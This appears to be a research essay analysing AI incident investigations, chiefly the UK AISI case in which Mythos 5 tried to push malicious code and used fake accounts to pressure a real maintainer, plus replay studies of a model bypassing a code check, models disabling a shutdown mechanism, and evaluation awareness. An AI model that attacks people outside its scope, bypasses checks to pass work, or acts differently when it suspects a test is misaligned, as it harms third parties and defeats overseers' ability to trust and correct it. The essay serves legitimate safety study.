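On October 23, 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of UK AISI's July incident. UK AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

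Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted that run just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. AISI's researchers edited this summary. Mythos 5 had described the people in it as "personas", so they first substituted neutral words, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the maintainer was out of scope. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers also directly questioned copies of the model given the same summaries.

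With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay, where continuing meant either preparing or attempting a harmful action. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 replays.

The other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Of the seven in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

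One explanation for the gap is that a direct question makes a model consider the harm it was ignoring. In Dekker's terms, its knowledge of that harm may be "inert" while it is focused on the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the replays with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation for Mythos 5, which they call motivated reasoning. They identified 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model. It often inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger,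 so the maintainer must be part of the test. This assumes the attack was part of the test, which was the point in question.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. In 18 of 25 runs, an AI grader judged that what the model saw during the replay counted against any connection between the maintainer and the test. It judged that the evidence favored a connection in only one run.

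Inert knowledge can't easily explain why the errors were all in the same direction, but it may explain the replays in which the model never considered harm. The distinction matters for prevention because a reminder could help an agent that has overlooked something, but an agent that reasons toward a convenient conclusion may find a way around the reminder.

### Mistake or misalignment?

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", divides bad actions into two kinds. An action is misalignment if the AI knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the AI caused harm without realizing it. A confused agent might need only a simple block on destructive commands, whereas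 an agent that intends to get around its overseers would probably get around the block too.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper built on six test environments, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the environment to test each one's predictions. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they look for several independent experiments that agree.

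In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic check to a software library and save the work, but the check found many old errors in the library and blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and left the errors unfixed. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had sincerely thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers concluded that it was being lazy.

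The researchers next tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work, expecting that a model with something to hide would prefer a narrow review. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. This is only weak evidence that it didn't expect disapproval, because it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover anything up.

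Replays can also show that suspicious behavior had an innocent cause. In one of the ten cases the essay reviews, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the behavior disappeared once the instructions gave the shutdown priority.

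Mythos 5 is hard to place in either of the essay's two categories. It repeatedly described its targets as simulated, which suggests a mistake, but it reached that conclusion by discounting evidence to the contrary, which fresh copies of the same model could read correctly. Investigators have the same difficulty classifying people who avoid finding out something inconvenient.

In studying local rationality, investigators can use replays to test an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis. In earlier case studies, Aditya and Gerson asked a model called Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to watch and target ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed such concerns in 65 percent of runs and gave many reasons at once. Removing the ethical content cut disclosure to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any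 other single change. Ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often, so ranking its motives by how often it mentioned them would have put them in the wrong order.

### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic's newer models attempted attacks much less often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

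According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether more recent Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they suspected they were being evaluated. AISI's researchers found that Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the more recent models did so far more often. A model may behave well only because it suspects a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues were not confident that better alignment explained the difference.

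Anthropic's September assessment has some direct evidence for the effect of training. Researchers continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions had the same starting point, so the difference is probably due to their later training.

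This doesn't settle the dispute, because the same exercises could also have taught the model to recognize tests. Anthropic measured biased reasoning in simulations too. A better test would compare versions of a model that suspect a test equally often. For now, it is reasonable to think that training helped, but not that the newer models would attack as rarely outside a test as they did in AISI's scenarios.

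The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of a test with no legitimate solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of action than AISI did, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the newer Claude models in both sets of results, but neither set is a good estimate of how often any of these models would do harm in ordinary use.

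A low rate isn't always a sign of restraint, either. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but its reasoning for holding back was mainly about practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome them.

Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and another without them, and released the second because employees found it much more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". At the time, the version without them did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier. The choice was therefore more defensible than it looks after the incidents. Still, the tests could not have ruled out a serious problem, because none of them combined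 an impossible task with mixed evidence about whether the situation was real.

### What replays can't settle

An agent's earlier steps influence its later ones, so a replay that starts in the middle of an attack can show much more about why the agent continued than about why it began. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 original runs at AISI, but it continued in all the replays with 16 clarifications, which started from a summary of an attack already under way.

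Anthropic measured this momentum by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read before acting, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. The rate fell to 55 percent with one turn of its own activity in between, and to 40 percent with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An investigator who tested the reminder in only one position could conclude that the model obeys such instructions or that it mostly ignores them, depending on the position.

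Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. In Aditya and Gerson's study, moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it noticeably reduced disclosure once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern. When several reasons are each nearly enough to produce an action, removing any one of them may have no visible effect. In the accidents Cook describes, by contrast, every cause is necessary.

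Models may also notice that a replay is not real. GPT-6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated in 89 percent of AISI's scenarios, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Such beliefs could skew a replay in either direction, because a model may act more recklessly if it thinks nothing is real, or more carefully if it thinks its conduct is being graded. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 attacked a real person while saying it was in a simulation, but the behavior is weaker evidence when the model really is in one.

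Investigators can replay an incident only if the model still exists and someone has kept the transcript and a copy of the files the agent was using. Live websites are harder to preserve, so another model usually has to imitate them. METR did not have the main model from the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not test whether the agent that wrote "peers doing it" would have continued without any peers.
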